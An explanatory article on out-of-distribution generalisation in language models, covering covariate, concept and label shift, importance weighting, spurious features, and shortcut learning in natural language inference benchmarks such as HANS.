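# Out-of-distribution generalisation of large language models: covariate shift, concept shift and spurious correlations

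## Training data, test data and the ways they can differ

Out-of-distribution generalisation is a machine-learning model's ability to give correct answers on data that differ systematically from its training data. A large language model is a neural network that processes text, a function with very many adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers set the parameters by training the model first to predict how passages of text continue, and then to answer questions and follow instructions. People then use the model on text that differs from the training text in subject, style, date and purpose, and its accuracy is often lower on such text.

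Why a model's accuracy falls on test data that differ from its training data depends on what has changed. The wording may be unfamiliar even though the same rule determines the right answers, or the test may include familiar questions whose right answers have changed. Accuracy often falls further if the model relies on a feature of the text that was correlated with the right answer in training, but whose correlation may not hold elsewhere.

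A little notation keeps these cases apart. Let X stand for an input, such as a question or a product review, and Y for the right answer to it. A distribution gives every pair of input and answer a probability, and that probability splits into two factors:

P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X)

P(X) is how often each input occurs. P(Y|X) is how likely each answer is to be correct for a given input; for most exam questions, it is 1 for one answer and 0 for the others. Test data are in-distribution if both are the same as in training, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if either differs. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025) define the terms this way in their survey, *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*.

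Much of the theory of machine learning assumes that neither factor changes. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) calls this assumption "the big lie in machine learning", a phrase it credits to Zoubin Ghahramani. Ordinary testing does not expose the problem, because researchers shuffle a single collection of data and set part of it aside as the test, which makes the test in-distribution by construction. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that shuffling also discards the record of which source each example came from, and without that record researchers cannot check whether a regularity holds from one source to the next. They call each source, with its own distribution, an environment. An environment can be a website, a year or a subject area.

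### Covariate shift, concept shift and label shift

In covariate shift, P(X) changes but P(Y|X) stays the same ("covariate" is statisticians' word for an input variable). *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) collects examples from language tasks. In work from 2020, models trained to find the answer to a question within a Wikipedia passage did poorly on passages from the New York Times, Reddit and Amazon product reviews. This is covariate shift because whether a sentence answers a question doesn't depend on the website it comes from. Classifiers of film reviews had similar trouble when moved between expert reviews and the longer reviews of ordinary viewers.

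In concept shift, P(Y|X) changes. For example, the right answer to "Who is the president of France?" changes over the years, while the question stays the same. P(X) may or may not change too. Even a model that learned the old relation perfectly will be wrong on inputs whose correct output has changed, and more data from the old period would not help.

Label shift is a change in the proportions of the answers, P(Y), while the distribution of inputs for each answer, P(X|Y), stays the same. Suppose 10% of the messages reaching a spam filter are spam, and a certain phrase is ten times as common in spam as in other mail. A message containing the phrase then has a 0.53 probability of being spam. If the share of spam rises to 50%, that probability rises to 0.91. Label shift therefore usually changes P(Y|X) too, but only because the starting odds have changed, and an engineer can correct for that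 without learning anything new about the content of spam.

Papers use these terms differently. Tamang and colleagues define concept shift as a change in P(Y|X), but they apply the term largely to answers that did not exist in training, as when a classifier trained on cats and dogs is given a fox. Li and colleagues classify new genres, biased datasets and deliberately perturbed text all as covariate shift. A paper's label for its shift is therefore worth checking against the two factors.

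### Importance weighting and its limits

Covariate shift has a textbook remedy. Let ℓ(f(X), Y) be the loss of a model f on one example, a number that is larger the worse the answer, and let the risk R be the average loss over a distribution. Write p_train(x) and p_test(x) for the probability of input x in training and in the test. Then

R_test(f) = Σₓ p_test(x) · Σᵧ P(y|x) ℓ(f(x), y)

= Σₓ p_train(x) · [p_test(x) / p_train(x)] · Σᵧ P(y|x) ℓ(f(x), y)

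= E_train[ w(X) · ℓ(f(X), Y) ], where w(x) = p_test(x) / p_train(x).

The middle line multiplies and divides by the same quantity, so test risk equals training risk with each example weighted by the ratio of its input's probability in the test data to its probability in the training data. For example, a sentiment classifier might err on 4% of film reviews and 20% of tweets. If the training data are 90% reviews and the test data are 90% tweets, the classifier's error is 5.6% on the training mixture and 18.4% on the test mixture. Weighting each review by 1/9 and each tweet by 9 recovers the 18.4% using only labelled examples from the training mixture, provided that reviews have the same distribution in both datasets and so do tweets. A developer can also train on the weighted loss to fit the model to the test mixture.

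The division requires p_train(x) to be above zero wherever p_test(x) is. This condition is called overlapping support, where a distribution's support is the set of inputs it can produce. If the training data contains no tweets, reweighting the reviews can't show how well the classifier does on tweets. Thin overlap is nearly as bad, because a few heavily weighted examples then determine the result. Arjovsky and colleagues argue that, without prior knowledge, there is no reason to expect a predictor to work outside the combined support of its training environments. One way around this limit is to assume that the right rule is simple enough to carry over, as a linear rule might. In the limiting case, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) state in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that no model can generalise to a test distribution that bears no resemblance to its training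 distribution.

For text, importance weights mostly can't be estimated for individual prompts, because a long prompt has probably never appeared word for word in the training data. Researchers have to reason about kinds of text instead.

These weights also cannot correct for concept shift, because their derivation assumes that P(y|x) is the same in the training and test distributions. If it differs, the correct weight is p_test(x, y) / p_train(x, y), and computing that requires labels from the test distribution, which are missing.

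### Core and spurious features: a worked example

A core feature, which many papers call an invariant feature, is a property of the input whose relation to the right answer holds in every environment considered. A spurious feature, or shortcut, predicts the answer in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. For example, position in the article is a shortcut in news summarisation. Li and colleagues cite counts from 2018 in which 88.6% of the reference summaries in a New York Times collection came from the first half of the article, against 71.7% for CNN and the Daily Mail and 69% for DUC, another set of news documents. A program that copied the opening of each text would do better on the New York Times than on the other collections, and would presumably do badly on a short story.

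Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, distinguish core from spurious features by P(feature|answer), which stays the same for a core feature and changes for a spurious one. If the proportions of the answers also stay the same, a feature that is core by their definition is also core by the definition above.

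Suppose a classifier reads product reviews and predicts whether the buyer was satisfied, as half the buyers were. Its inputs are two features, whether the wording is approving and whether the review ends in an exclamation mark. The wording matches the buyer's satisfaction 75% of the time on every website, since some buyers are sarcastic and some are just polite. The exclamation mark matches it 90% of the time on the website that supplied the training data, but only 10% of the time on the test website, where mostly angry buyers use exclamation marks. The two features are independent among satisfied buyers and also among dissatisfied ones. The numbers follow a two-feature problem in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021), simplified here to a single training environment.

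Independence lets the evidence add up. Approving wording multiplies the odds that the buyer was satisfied by 0.75/0.25 = 3, and an exclamation mark multiplies them by 0.90/0.10 = 9. The natural logarithms of these are 1.10 and 2.20. The starting odds are even, so on the training site

log-odds of "satisfied" = ±1.10 (wording) ± 2.20 (exclamation mark),

with a plus where the feature points to yes and a minus where it points to no. When the two disagree, the larger term always decides the sign. The best possible predictor on the training site therefore follows the exclamation mark on every single review. It scores 90% there and 10% on the test site. A predictor that followed the wording would score 75% on both.

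Ordinary training adjusts the parameters to minimise the average loss over the training examples, which is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM). ERM has worked correctly in this example, and adding a million more reviews from the same site would not change the result.

Arjovsky and colleagues built a spurious correlation into images of handwritten digits. They labelled each image by whether the digit was below five, then flipped a quarter of the labels, so that shape agreed with label 75% of the time. They coloured the images red or green to match the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in another and 10% in the test. Predicting the label from colour alone would give about 85% accuracy in training and 10% in the test. Their network, trained by empirical risk minimisation, scored 87.4% in training and 17.1% in the test. A network trained the same way on grey images scored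 73.5% and 73.0%.

A spurious feature does not always determine a predictor's answers. Kamath and colleagues also worked out a case in which the core feature agrees with the label 90% of the time and the spurious one only 75% to 80%. The predictor that does best on the training data then gives the same yes-or-no answers as the core feature would, and the spurious feature affects only its confidence. Even so, the predictor's loss rises from about 0.15 to 0.28 when the spurious correlation reverses.

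Over the full input, meaning both features together, the move from one review site to the other is a concept shift:

| Approving wording | Exclamation mark | Share of reviews, training | Share of reviews, test | P(satisfied), training | P(satisfied), test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 35% | 15% | 0.96 | 0.25 |
| yes | no | 15% | 35% | 0.25 | 0.96 |
| no | yes | 15% | 35% | 0.75 | 0.04 |
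| no | no | 35% | 15% | 0.04 | 0.75 |

An approving review with no exclamation mark comes from a satisfied buyer with probability 0.25 on the training site and 0.96 on the test site. P(X) also differs between the sites, but using importance weights to correct for this would be badly misleading. Reweighting the training reviews to the test site's proportions gives the exclamation-mark rule an estimated accuracy of 81% on the test site, where its true accuracy is 10%.

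Even before any shift, average accuracy does not reveal the exclamation-mark rule's weakness. The training reviews can be sorted into four groups by label and spurious feature. The rule classifies every review correctly in the two groups where mark and label agree, and every review incorrectly in the other two. Its worst-group accuracy, meaning its accuracy in the group where it does worst, is therefore 0%, compared with 75% for a rule that follows the wording.

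### When the core feature settles the answer

If the wording instead always agrees with the buyer's satisfaction, and nothing else changes, P(Y|X) is the same on both sites, because approving wording means a satisfied buyer whatever the punctuation. Only P(X) differs, since the two features disagree in 10% of reviews on the training site and 90% on the test site. The reversal of the exclamation mark was a concept shift when the wording was unreliable, but here it is only a covariate shift. Importance weights are therefore valid, with a weight of 9 for training reviews in which the features disagree and 1/9 for those in which they agree.

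Whether the data or the model is at fault for a failure depends on how reliable the wording is. When the wording was right only 75% of the time, a model that scored 10% on the test site by following the exclamation mark had learned the best rule its training data supported. When the wording is always right, following it scores 100% on the training site, compared with 90% for the exclamation mark, so a model that still follows the mark has missed a better rule in the data. Many language tasks resemble this second case. For example, the quantities in an arithmetic problem and the relations between them determine its answer, whatever names the problem uses.

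The one condition is that the training data must contain some reviews in which the features predict different labels. If the exclamation mark had always matched the label, both rules would have fitted the training data perfectly, and most of the test reviews would have been outside the training support.

Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020) proved a more general form of the contrast in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*. Under covariate shift, ERM learns the right rule given enough data. When the spurious feature is an effect of the label, or shares a hidden cause with it, P(Y|X) can change between environments, and ERM stays biased even with unlimited data in the linear and polynomial models they studied. They also tested several versions of the coloured-digit task. ERM did about as well as a method designed to find invariant features in the covariate-shift version, but it did poorly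 in the others regardless of the amount of data.

The assumption of enough data is generous, and trained networks often fall short of the guarantee. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) studies tasks in which the core feature fully determines the label, such as reading hair colour from a photograph. Ordinary training still produces networks that rely on the shortcut, which the paper connects with the tendency of gradient-based training to produce wide margins between classes. The examples that contradict a shortcut can also be very few. In the coloured digits that Barsbey and colleagues used, the colour conflicted with the digit in 2.5% of the training images, so a network could in principle classify the other images by colour and memorise the exceptions.

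In the monograph *From Approximation to Emergence*, Zhao (2026) gives a similar example where a core feature determines the label in every environment. Zhao suggests that the shortcut may be easier for a network to learn than the core feature, which could account for the failure. Zhao also suggests that the shortcut may be more predictive in training, but this is impossible in the example because the core feature is never wrong.

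### The kind of shift depends on what counts as input

The type of shift, if any, also depends on what the analyst includes in X. In the earlier example of reviews whose wording is right 75% of the time, if X is the wording alone, P(X) and P(Y|X) are the same on both sites, so there is no shift. If X also includes the exclamation mark, there is a concept shift. If X includes the website's name as well, P(Y|X) is stable again, because the website determines which label the mark goes with.

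Ahuja and colleagues formalise part of this. They assume that there is a representation Φ, a function that keeps some parts of the input X and drops others, for which P(Y|Φ(X)) is the same in every environment. Covariate shift is the special case in which Φ can keep the whole input.

For a language model the choice has practical consequences. The input is the prompt, the text that the model receives, and a user can write into it whatever the right answer depends on. Let Q be a question and R the rule or state of affairs in force. For the question alone,

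P(Y|Q) = Σᵣ P(Y|Q, R = r) · P(R = r|Q),

and this changes whenever the mix of rules changes, while P(Y|Q, R) does not. The question about the French president undergoes a concept shift from one presidency to the next. Put an article about the latest election in front of it, ask who the president is according to the article, and the right answer is the same in any year. What remains is covariate shift, since the combination of article and question may be unlike anything in training. Models can often use such material through in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task or a fact from the prompt without any change to the parameters.

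Stating the new rule in the prompt does not guarantee a right answer. Training also disposes a model towards certain answers before it takes account of the particular prompt, and researchers often call this disposition the model's prior. When the prompt conflicts with the prior, the model may give the answer that was right in training. Such an error is not due to missing information, because the new rule was in the prompt.

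### What a language model was trained on

The review example assumes that the training distribution is known, but for most large language models hardly anyone outside the developer knows it. Training has at least two stages. Pretraining teaches the model to predict the next piece of text in a very large general corpus. Fine-tuning then trains it on a smaller dataset to produce particular behaviour. This dataset may contain model answers to instructions and, as Zhao describes, pairs of responses in which a person or an automated judge has marked one as better. Some of those responses can come from the model itself, so the distribution of fine-tuning data may change during training. Developers of the leading commercial models publish little detail about the data for either stage.

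In pretraining, the label Y for a passage X is whatever its author wrote next, true or not. Arjovsky and colleagues suggest that P(Y|X) is often stable across environments when people produce the label by looking at the input, as paid annotators do, but that it may vary when a model predicts one part of the data from another. Pretraining is the second kind of task, because the model predicts text from earlier text. The same opening sentence may continue differently in an encyclopaedia than on a forum.

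When a language model's accuracy drops on an altered test, researchers usually infer that the test is out of distribution, meaning that the training data contained little like it. But the drop may have another cause, such as the altered questions being harder for anyone. High scores are also ambiguous. Yu and colleagues warn that test information can leak in through pretraining, so a model may be repeating answers from its training data.

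Researchers deal with uncertainty about training data in several ways. Some train a small model from scratch on data they have chosen or generated themselves, so they know the training distribution, but it is unclear whether a large commercial model would behave the same way. Others take test items that were very probably in a model's training data, change a name, a number or a rule, and compare accuracy before and after, though the edit may change an item's difficulty as well as its familiarity. Researchers can also test with text written, or facts established, after a model's training cutoff, the date at which the collection of its training data ended. If the stated cutoff is accurate, such material cannot have been in the training data, but much of it may still be similar enough that it is not far out of distribution.

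## Natural language inference: the word-overlap shortcut and why training selects it

When fine-tuning data are public, researchers can count how many training examples support a shortcut and how many contradict it. They have done this for natural language inference (NLI), in which a model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and chooses one of three labels. Entailment means that the hypothesis must be true if the premise is, contradiction means that it must be false, and neutral means that it could be either. For example, "Finally she turned back to him" entails "She turned to him".

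This work has mostly used two large datasets: SNLI (2015), whose premises come from image captions, and MultiNLI (2018), whose premises come from several genres of text. For both, crowd workers read a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label. Some labels are doubtful, but the meanings of the two sentences generally determine the label. NLI therefore resembles the review example in which the wording always agrees with the buyer's satisfaction.

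### Labels that one sentence gives away

The label in natural language inference depends on how the hypothesis relates to the premise, so the hypothesis alone should be of little use for predicting it. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It scored 67.0% on SNLI and 53.9% on MultiNLI, compared with about 34% and 35% for always choosing the most common label.

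The clues came from the workers' writing habits, and Gururangan and colleagues call the resulting patterns annotation artefacts. To write a contradiction, workers often used a negation such as "nobody" or "never". For a neutral hypothesis, they tended to add a purpose or a detail that the premise left open. For an entailed hypothesis, they replaced specific words with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal". The SNLI instructions may have encouraged this use of general words. Their sample premise was about two dogs running through a field, and the entailed hypothesis was "There are animals outdoors". Both "animal" and "outdoors" were among the five words most strongly associated with entailment.

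The classifier still scored 52.3% on MultiNLI's second test set, which is drawn from genres outside the training data. If each genre counts as an environment, the artefacts look like core features, because they predict the label about equally well in every genre. They are spurious only when the environments include hypotheses that other people wrote under other instructions.

Some workers apparently produced entailed hypotheses by deleting words from the premise. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses consist entirely of words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. Since the three labels are about equally common, roughly 96% of hypotheses with no new words are entailed.

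To test whether full NLI models also used artefacts, Gururangan and colleagues split the test sets into items that the hypothesis-only classifier got right ("easy") and items that it got wrong ("hard"). The best of their three models scored 87.6% on the easy part of MultiNLI and 64.1% on the hard part. This gap suggests that the models did use artefacts, but the hard items may also be harder for other reasons. A more decisive test needs pairs for which the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

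### The HANS test

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced such a test, HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems). It targets three rules of thumb that a model might learn from MultiNLI.

- The lexical overlap heuristic treats a premise as entailing any hypothesis made up of its words. It fails on "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor".
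- The subsequence heuristic treats a premise as entailing any unbroken run of its words. It fails on "The doctor near the actor danced" and "The actor danced".
- The constituent heuristic treats a premise as entailing any complete grammatical unit within it. It fails on "If the artist slept, the actor ran" and "The artist slept".

The rules are nested, since every grammatical unit in the premise is an unbroken run of its words, and every such run overlaps fully with the premise. McCoy and colleagues nevertheless made sure that no test item for a broader rule also fell under a narrower one.

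For each heuristic, HANS has five sentence templates in which the heuristic gives the right answer and five in which it gives the wrong one. Each template has 1,000 pairs, which makes 30,000 in all. The nouns and verbs were chosen to combine plausibly in either order, so that a model could not reject a hypothesis just because it was absurd, such as a book reading a student. Every verb occurs at least 50 times in MultiNLI's training set in the relevant constructions. HANS has two labels, entailment and non-entailment, and an answer of "neutral" or "contradiction" counts as non-entailment.

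McCoy and colleagues tested four models trained on MultiNLI. The strongest, a pretrained language model called BERT, scored 84% on MultiNLI's own test set. On the HANS pairs where the answer is entailment, it scored 95%, 99% and 98% for the three heuristics in the order above. On the pairs where the answer is non-entailment, it scored 16%, 4% and 16%, when guessing would give 50%. BERT was answering "entailment" almost every time, which made its average over all six parts about 55%, close to the score from guessing.

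BERT's accuracy on non-entailed pairs varied with sentence structure. It got 39% right when the premise joined two nouns with "and", as in the premise "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" with the hypothesis "The actor saw the doctor". It got none right when the hypothesis only swapped the premise's subject and object.

Sentence difficulty does not explain this pattern. Crowd workers scored 76% on a sample of HANS, below the 92% an earlier study found for MultiNLI, but their accuracy was almost the same on entailed pairs (75%) as on non-entailed ones (77%). Three linguists unfamiliar with the project scored 97%.

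The move from MultiNLI to HANS is a covariate shift in the sense of the previous section. Swapping subject and object changes a sentence's meaning in both datasets, and only the frequency of such pairs differs.

### A hundred runs of the same training

The original HANS result for BERT came from a single fine-tuned model. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI 100 times. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and in the random starting weights of the small classifier on top of BERT. All 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MultiNLI's development set, the in-distribution test. On the non-entailed lexical-overlap pairs in HANS, they scored from 5% to 55%. On the subject–object swaps, which the original model had failed completely, scores ranged from 0% to 66%, with a mean of 19%.

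The table shows the two studies' results for BERT and the number of MultiNLI training pairs that support or contradict each heuristic. Because the heuristics are nested, each row's counts include those in the rows below it.

| Heuristic | Supporting pairs in MultiNLI | Contradicting pairs in MultiNLI | Single run: entailed HANS pairs | Single run: non-entailed HANS pairs | 100 runs: non-entailed HANS pairs, mean (range) |
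|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 2,158 | 261 | 95% | 16% | 28% (5–55%) |
| Subsequence | 1,274 | 72 | 99% | 4% | 5% (1–14%) |
| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 | 98% | 16% | 13% (3–24%) |

Subtracting the rows gives the counts for pairs that fall under lexical overlap alone. Of these 1,073 pairs, 189 (18%) contradict the heuristic, compared with about 5% in each of the narrower categories. BERT's mean accuracy over the 100 runs was also highest for lexical overlap. More counterexamples may have helped, although the three categories also test different grammar.

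McCoy and colleagues suggest that the training loss has many minima that are equally good on MultiNLI, so the random details of a run determine which one it reaches. Later work on the same 100 models supports the idea of separate minima. Juneja and colleagues, as cited in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), found that the models that did relatively well on the lexical-overlap pairs and the models that failed on them lie in different basins of the loss landscape (the loss as a function of the model's parameters).

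A developer cannot pick out the better runs from their MultiNLI scores, which all lie within 1.2 percentage points of each other. Choosing the run with the best validation score may gain very little even in in-distribution accuracy. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes 1,000 fine-tuning runs of BERT on a paraphrase task, where the 15% of runs with the best validation scores beat the average test score by only 0.09%. These comparisons hold the model and training data fixed. A later section covers whether scores on familiar data predict scores on unfamiliar data across different models.

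### Why a sufficient core feature can still lose out

Word overlap gives the right answer for 89% of the fully overlapping pairs in MultiNLI, about as often as the exclamation mark did in the review example. Using the meaning of the sentences would be more accurate, but training puts little pressure on a model to do so. Answering "entailment" for every fully overlapping pair would mislabel only 261 of the 392,702 training examples, less than 0.1%. McCoy and colleagues point out that 133 of the 261 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could handle those by learning a second shortcut about negation.

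Scarce counterexamples do not fully explain why training selects the shortcut, because the rule based on meaning fits every example, including the counterexamples. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, asked why training would not find that rule. They studied tasks that should be easy, in which a linear rule on the core feature always gives the correct label. The spurious feature takes only two values and is independent of the core feature among examples with the same label. They found two mechanisms by which a linear classifier still comes to rely on the spurious feature.

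A small classifier shows both. Let y be +1 if the premise entails the hypothesis and −1 if it does not. Let c be the evidence from the grammar of the two sentences, which always has the same sign as y, and whose size |c| measures how clear the evidence is. Let s be +1 if the hypothesis uses only words from the premise and −1 otherwise, and suppose that s agrees with y in 90% of training examples. The classifier computes

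score = w·c + v·s

and answers "entailment" if the score is positive. Then y times the score equals w|c| + v where overlap agrees with the label, and w|c| − v where it conflicts. A positive value means a correct answer. A classifier that ignores overlap has v = 0.

#### Geometric skew

Many choices of w and v classify all the training examples correctly. Among the choices that make y times the score at least 1 on every training example, the maximum-margin classifier has the smallest w² + v². Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts the weights step by step in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. On data that a linear rule can separate, gradient descent with a standard loss approaches the maximum-margin classifier if it runs long enough.

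If |c| = 1 for every example, the conditions are w + v ≥ 1 and w − v ≥ 1. The smallest solution is w = 1 and v = 0, so the classifier ignores overlap. The 90% correlation makes no difference, because more examples of the same kind add no new conditions.

In real data some examples are less clear than others, and a large group is likely to contain more extreme cases than a small one. Suppose that the least clear example has |c| = 0.25 in the majority group, where overlap agrees with the label, and |c| = 1 in the minority group, where it conflicts. The conditions become

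0.25w + v ≥ 1 and w − v ≥ 1.

Using grammar alone would require w = 4, which gives w² + v² = 16. The solution with the smallest w² + v² is w = 1.6 and v = 0.6, which gives 2.92. A small weight on overlap helps with the unclear majority examples, so grammar needs less weight, and that weight is still enough for the minority.

When overlap conflicts with the label in new data, the classifier is right only if 1.6|c| > 0.6, which means |c| > 0.375. It gets a conflicting pair with |c| = 0.3 wrong, although the grammar would have given the right answer.

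Nagarajan and colleagues call this geometric skew and prove a general version. Let r be the size of the weights needed to classify the minority group by the core feature alone, divided by the size needed to classify the whole dataset by that feature alone. With s equal to ±1, v lies between 1 − 2√r and 1/r − 1. In the example, r is 1/4, which gives loose bounds of 0 and 3. As the minority group shrinks, r falls towards zero and the lower bound on v rises towards 1. The argument depends on larger datasets needing larger weights, which they observed in image data but did not derive.

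#### Statistical skew

The second mechanism operates even when |c| = 1 throughout and the maximum-margin classifier ignores overlap, because training stops long before it gets there. Take the exponential loss, the average of e raised to the power of minus y times the score:

loss = 0.9·e^−(w+v) + 0.1·e^−(w−v).

Start with both weights at zero. The first steps of gradient descent increase w at a rate of 0.9 + 0.1 = 1 and v at a rate of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the classifier absorbs the correlation at the outset. In the limit of very small steps the weights have an exact solution at training time t:

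w + v = ln(1 + 1.8t) and w − v = ln(1 + 0.2t).

| Training time t | w (grammar) | v (overlap) | v/w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 2.02 | 0.92 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 4.12 | 1.08 | 0.26 |
| 1,000 | 6.40 | 1.10 | 0.17 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.30 | 1.10 | 0.08 |

A conflicting pair receives the right answer only if its clarity |c| exceeds the ratio v/w. This ratio falls towards zero extremely slowly, because once the classifier is right about an example with some confidence, that example contributes almost nothing to the loss, and the steps that would correct the balance become tiny. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that the ratio shrinks in proportion to 1/ln t, multiplied by a factor that grows with the strength of the correlation between overlap and label. If overlap had agreed with the label only half the time, v would have stayed at zero throughout.

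They also isolated statistical skew in neural networks. They started with images in which an added spurious feature agreed with the label exactly half the time, then duplicated the agreeing images until these outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicates add no new points, so they leave the geometry unchanged. Networks trained on the duplicated set nevertheless relied more on the spurious feature, for both handwritten digits and small photographs.

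#### Simplicity bias

An older explanation is based on how hard each feature is to learn. Nagarajan and colleagues summarise a line of work, including a 2020 paper by Shah and colleagues, in which the core and spurious features both predict the label perfectly but the spurious one is simpler, for example because a straight line separates its values. Gradient descent then tends to produce a network that uses the simpler feature, a tendency known as simplicity bias.

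Word overlap is plausibly the simpler feature in NLI. A model can detect it by checking whether each word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise, whereas the correct answer depends on who did what to whom. BERT had some of the grammatical knowledge needed to work that out. McCoy and colleagues cite a test in which the same pretrained model did well at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects. They conclude that MultiNLI did not make clear how to apply that knowledge to inference.

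### What carries over to a large pretrained model

Fine-tuning BERT on MultiNLI meets several conditions of the linear analysis, at least roughly. The core feature nearly always determines the label, counterexamples to the shortcut are scarce, and training is short, with only three passes over the data in each of the 100 runs. As in the linear analysis, fine-tuning also uses gradient descent on a loss that flattens out once an answer is confidently right.

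The linear analysis makes other assumptions that don't hold for BERT and HANS. BERT does not receive grammar and overlap as two separate numbers, and training changes the features as well as the weights on them. Overlap and meaning are not independent, because both depend on the same words. The analysis lets only the spurious feature change, but HANS sentences come from templates and also differ from MultiNLI's in vocabulary and style. The analysis can't explain the spread between runs, because its loss has a single valley and 100 runs would end up close to the same classifier. Nagarajan and colleagues claim a complete explanation only for linear models on easy tasks, and they expect deep networks to fail in additional ways.

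This argument is even harder to extend to current large language models. These models can label a sentence pair from an instruction in the prompt, without any fine-tuning on MultiNLI, and outsiders can rarely count how often word overlap coincided with entailment in their training text. Simplicity bias doesn't depend on a linear classifier, but it is also hard to apply here, because extensive pretraining may make grammatical relations about as easy to use as word overlap.

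### Would more counterexamples have solved it?

BERT's failure on HANS might reflect a gap in MultiNLI rather than a limit of the model. To test this, McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new pairs to the training data, generated in the same way as HANS but without repeating any of its items. Half of them contradicted a heuristic, providing 15,000 counterexamples compared with 261 in MultiNLI. After retraining, BERT scored 100% on all six parts of HANS, and its accuracy on MultiNLI rose slightly, from 84.1% to 84.4%. The model could evidently represent the distinctions needed for HANS.

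A perfect score could also come from learning the templates, so McCoy and colleagues repeated the experiment with some of the 30 sentence types left out of the added data. Some of what BERT learned transferred to the omitted types. It scored 100% on subject–object swaps with none in the added data, compared with 0% after ordinary training. In other cases it learned a new shortcut. When the added data contained non-entailed passives but no entailed ones, accuracy on entailed passives fell from 100% to 0%, probably because the model now took any passive premise as a sign of non-entailment.

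They also tested BERT on another research group's sentences, which compared two things using "more" and "less" and had a different vocabulary from HANS. Adding counterexamples to the training data raised accuracy on the non-entailed pairs from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones. The lack of counterexamples therefore explains much of the original failure, but adding them did not reliably teach BERT the general rule.

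Deleting the examples that support a shortcut has a similar weakness. Gururangan and colleagues note that if a developer removes every contradiction containing "no", the word then occurs mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses and becomes a clue to those labels. Developers can instead give more weight to the counterexamples already in the data, as the group-based training methods in a later section do.

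The number of counterexamples matters for larger models too. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 200 arithmetic examples that fitted two rules equally well. In every example, the answer was both the first number plus two and the second number minus two, so more examples of the same kind could not have distinguished the rules. On new items where the rules disagreed, the model followed the first rule 65.3% of the time and the second 34.7%.

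In another of their tests, the training data included some counterexamples. Some of the medical case descriptions used for training came with a suggested diagnosis, which was right 70% of the time. When the test suggestions were misleading, the fine-tuned model's accuracy fell to 37.0%, from 65.8% on the same cases without suggestions. The shortcut may have been partly justified, as with the unreliable wording in the review example, because the model could not reliably diagnose from the clinical evidence alone.

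### What larger pretraining changed

Pretraining already seemed to help in 2019. BERT scored 16% on the non-entailed lexical-overlap pairs, while the three models trained only on MultiNLI scored 1% or 2%. McCoy and colleagues could not tell whether BERT did better because it was trained on more text or because it had a different architecture.

Ordinary fine-tuning on MultiNLI still produces the shortcut in models of BERT's size. In a new measurement from *UNMASK* (2026), a study of methods for finding shortcuts, BERT scored 84.6% on MultiNLI but 9.5% on the non-entailed lexical-overlap pairs. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025), the ordinarily fine-tuned models answered "entailment" on 94.7% of HANS. Half the pairs are non-entailed, so the models got at most about 11% of those right. In the same paper, adding a graph of each sentence's meaning to the input shifted the models so far towards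 "non-entailment" that they often gave that answer even when overlap was high. A higher score on the non-entailed half of HANS can therefore come from a general preference for that answer, so it is hard to interpret without the score on the entailed half.

The newest test of current models uses annotation artefacts rather than HANS. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) examined eight large language models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Qwen3.8-27B and Grok 4.7, without fine-tuning them for the task. They deleted all the nouns from both sentences, which often leaves too little for a person to judge, and measured how much of each model's accuracy above chance remained. A model that scores 90% on complete sentences and 70% without nouns, where chance is 33.3%, keeps (70 − 33.3)/(90 − 33.3), or 65%, of its accuracy above chance.

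On MultiNLI, the seven models that answered directly kept 36% to 70%, and a fine-tuned model of BERT's generation kept 72%. On ANLI, a dataset whose writers tried to fool strong models and so left fewer clues, the range was 14% to 29%. Grok 4.7, which reasons before answering, kept 43% on MultiNLI and 38% on ANLI, though on a smaller sample.

The models might have memorised MultiNLI during pretraining instead of using its clues. To separate the two explanations, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis built 368 new pairs from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Two other language models wrote most of the hypotheses, some in MultiNLI's style and some under instructions that ruled out the best-known clues, and volunteers checked the labels. When nouns were removed, all eight models kept more of their accuracy on the MultiNLI-style pairs (50% to 75%) than on the pairs without those clues (37%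 to 57%). When everything except nouns and verbs was removed, including negations and other small words, all seven models tested kept more of their accuracy on the pairs without the clues. This is good evidence that current models can pick up annotation artefacts in text they have never seen.

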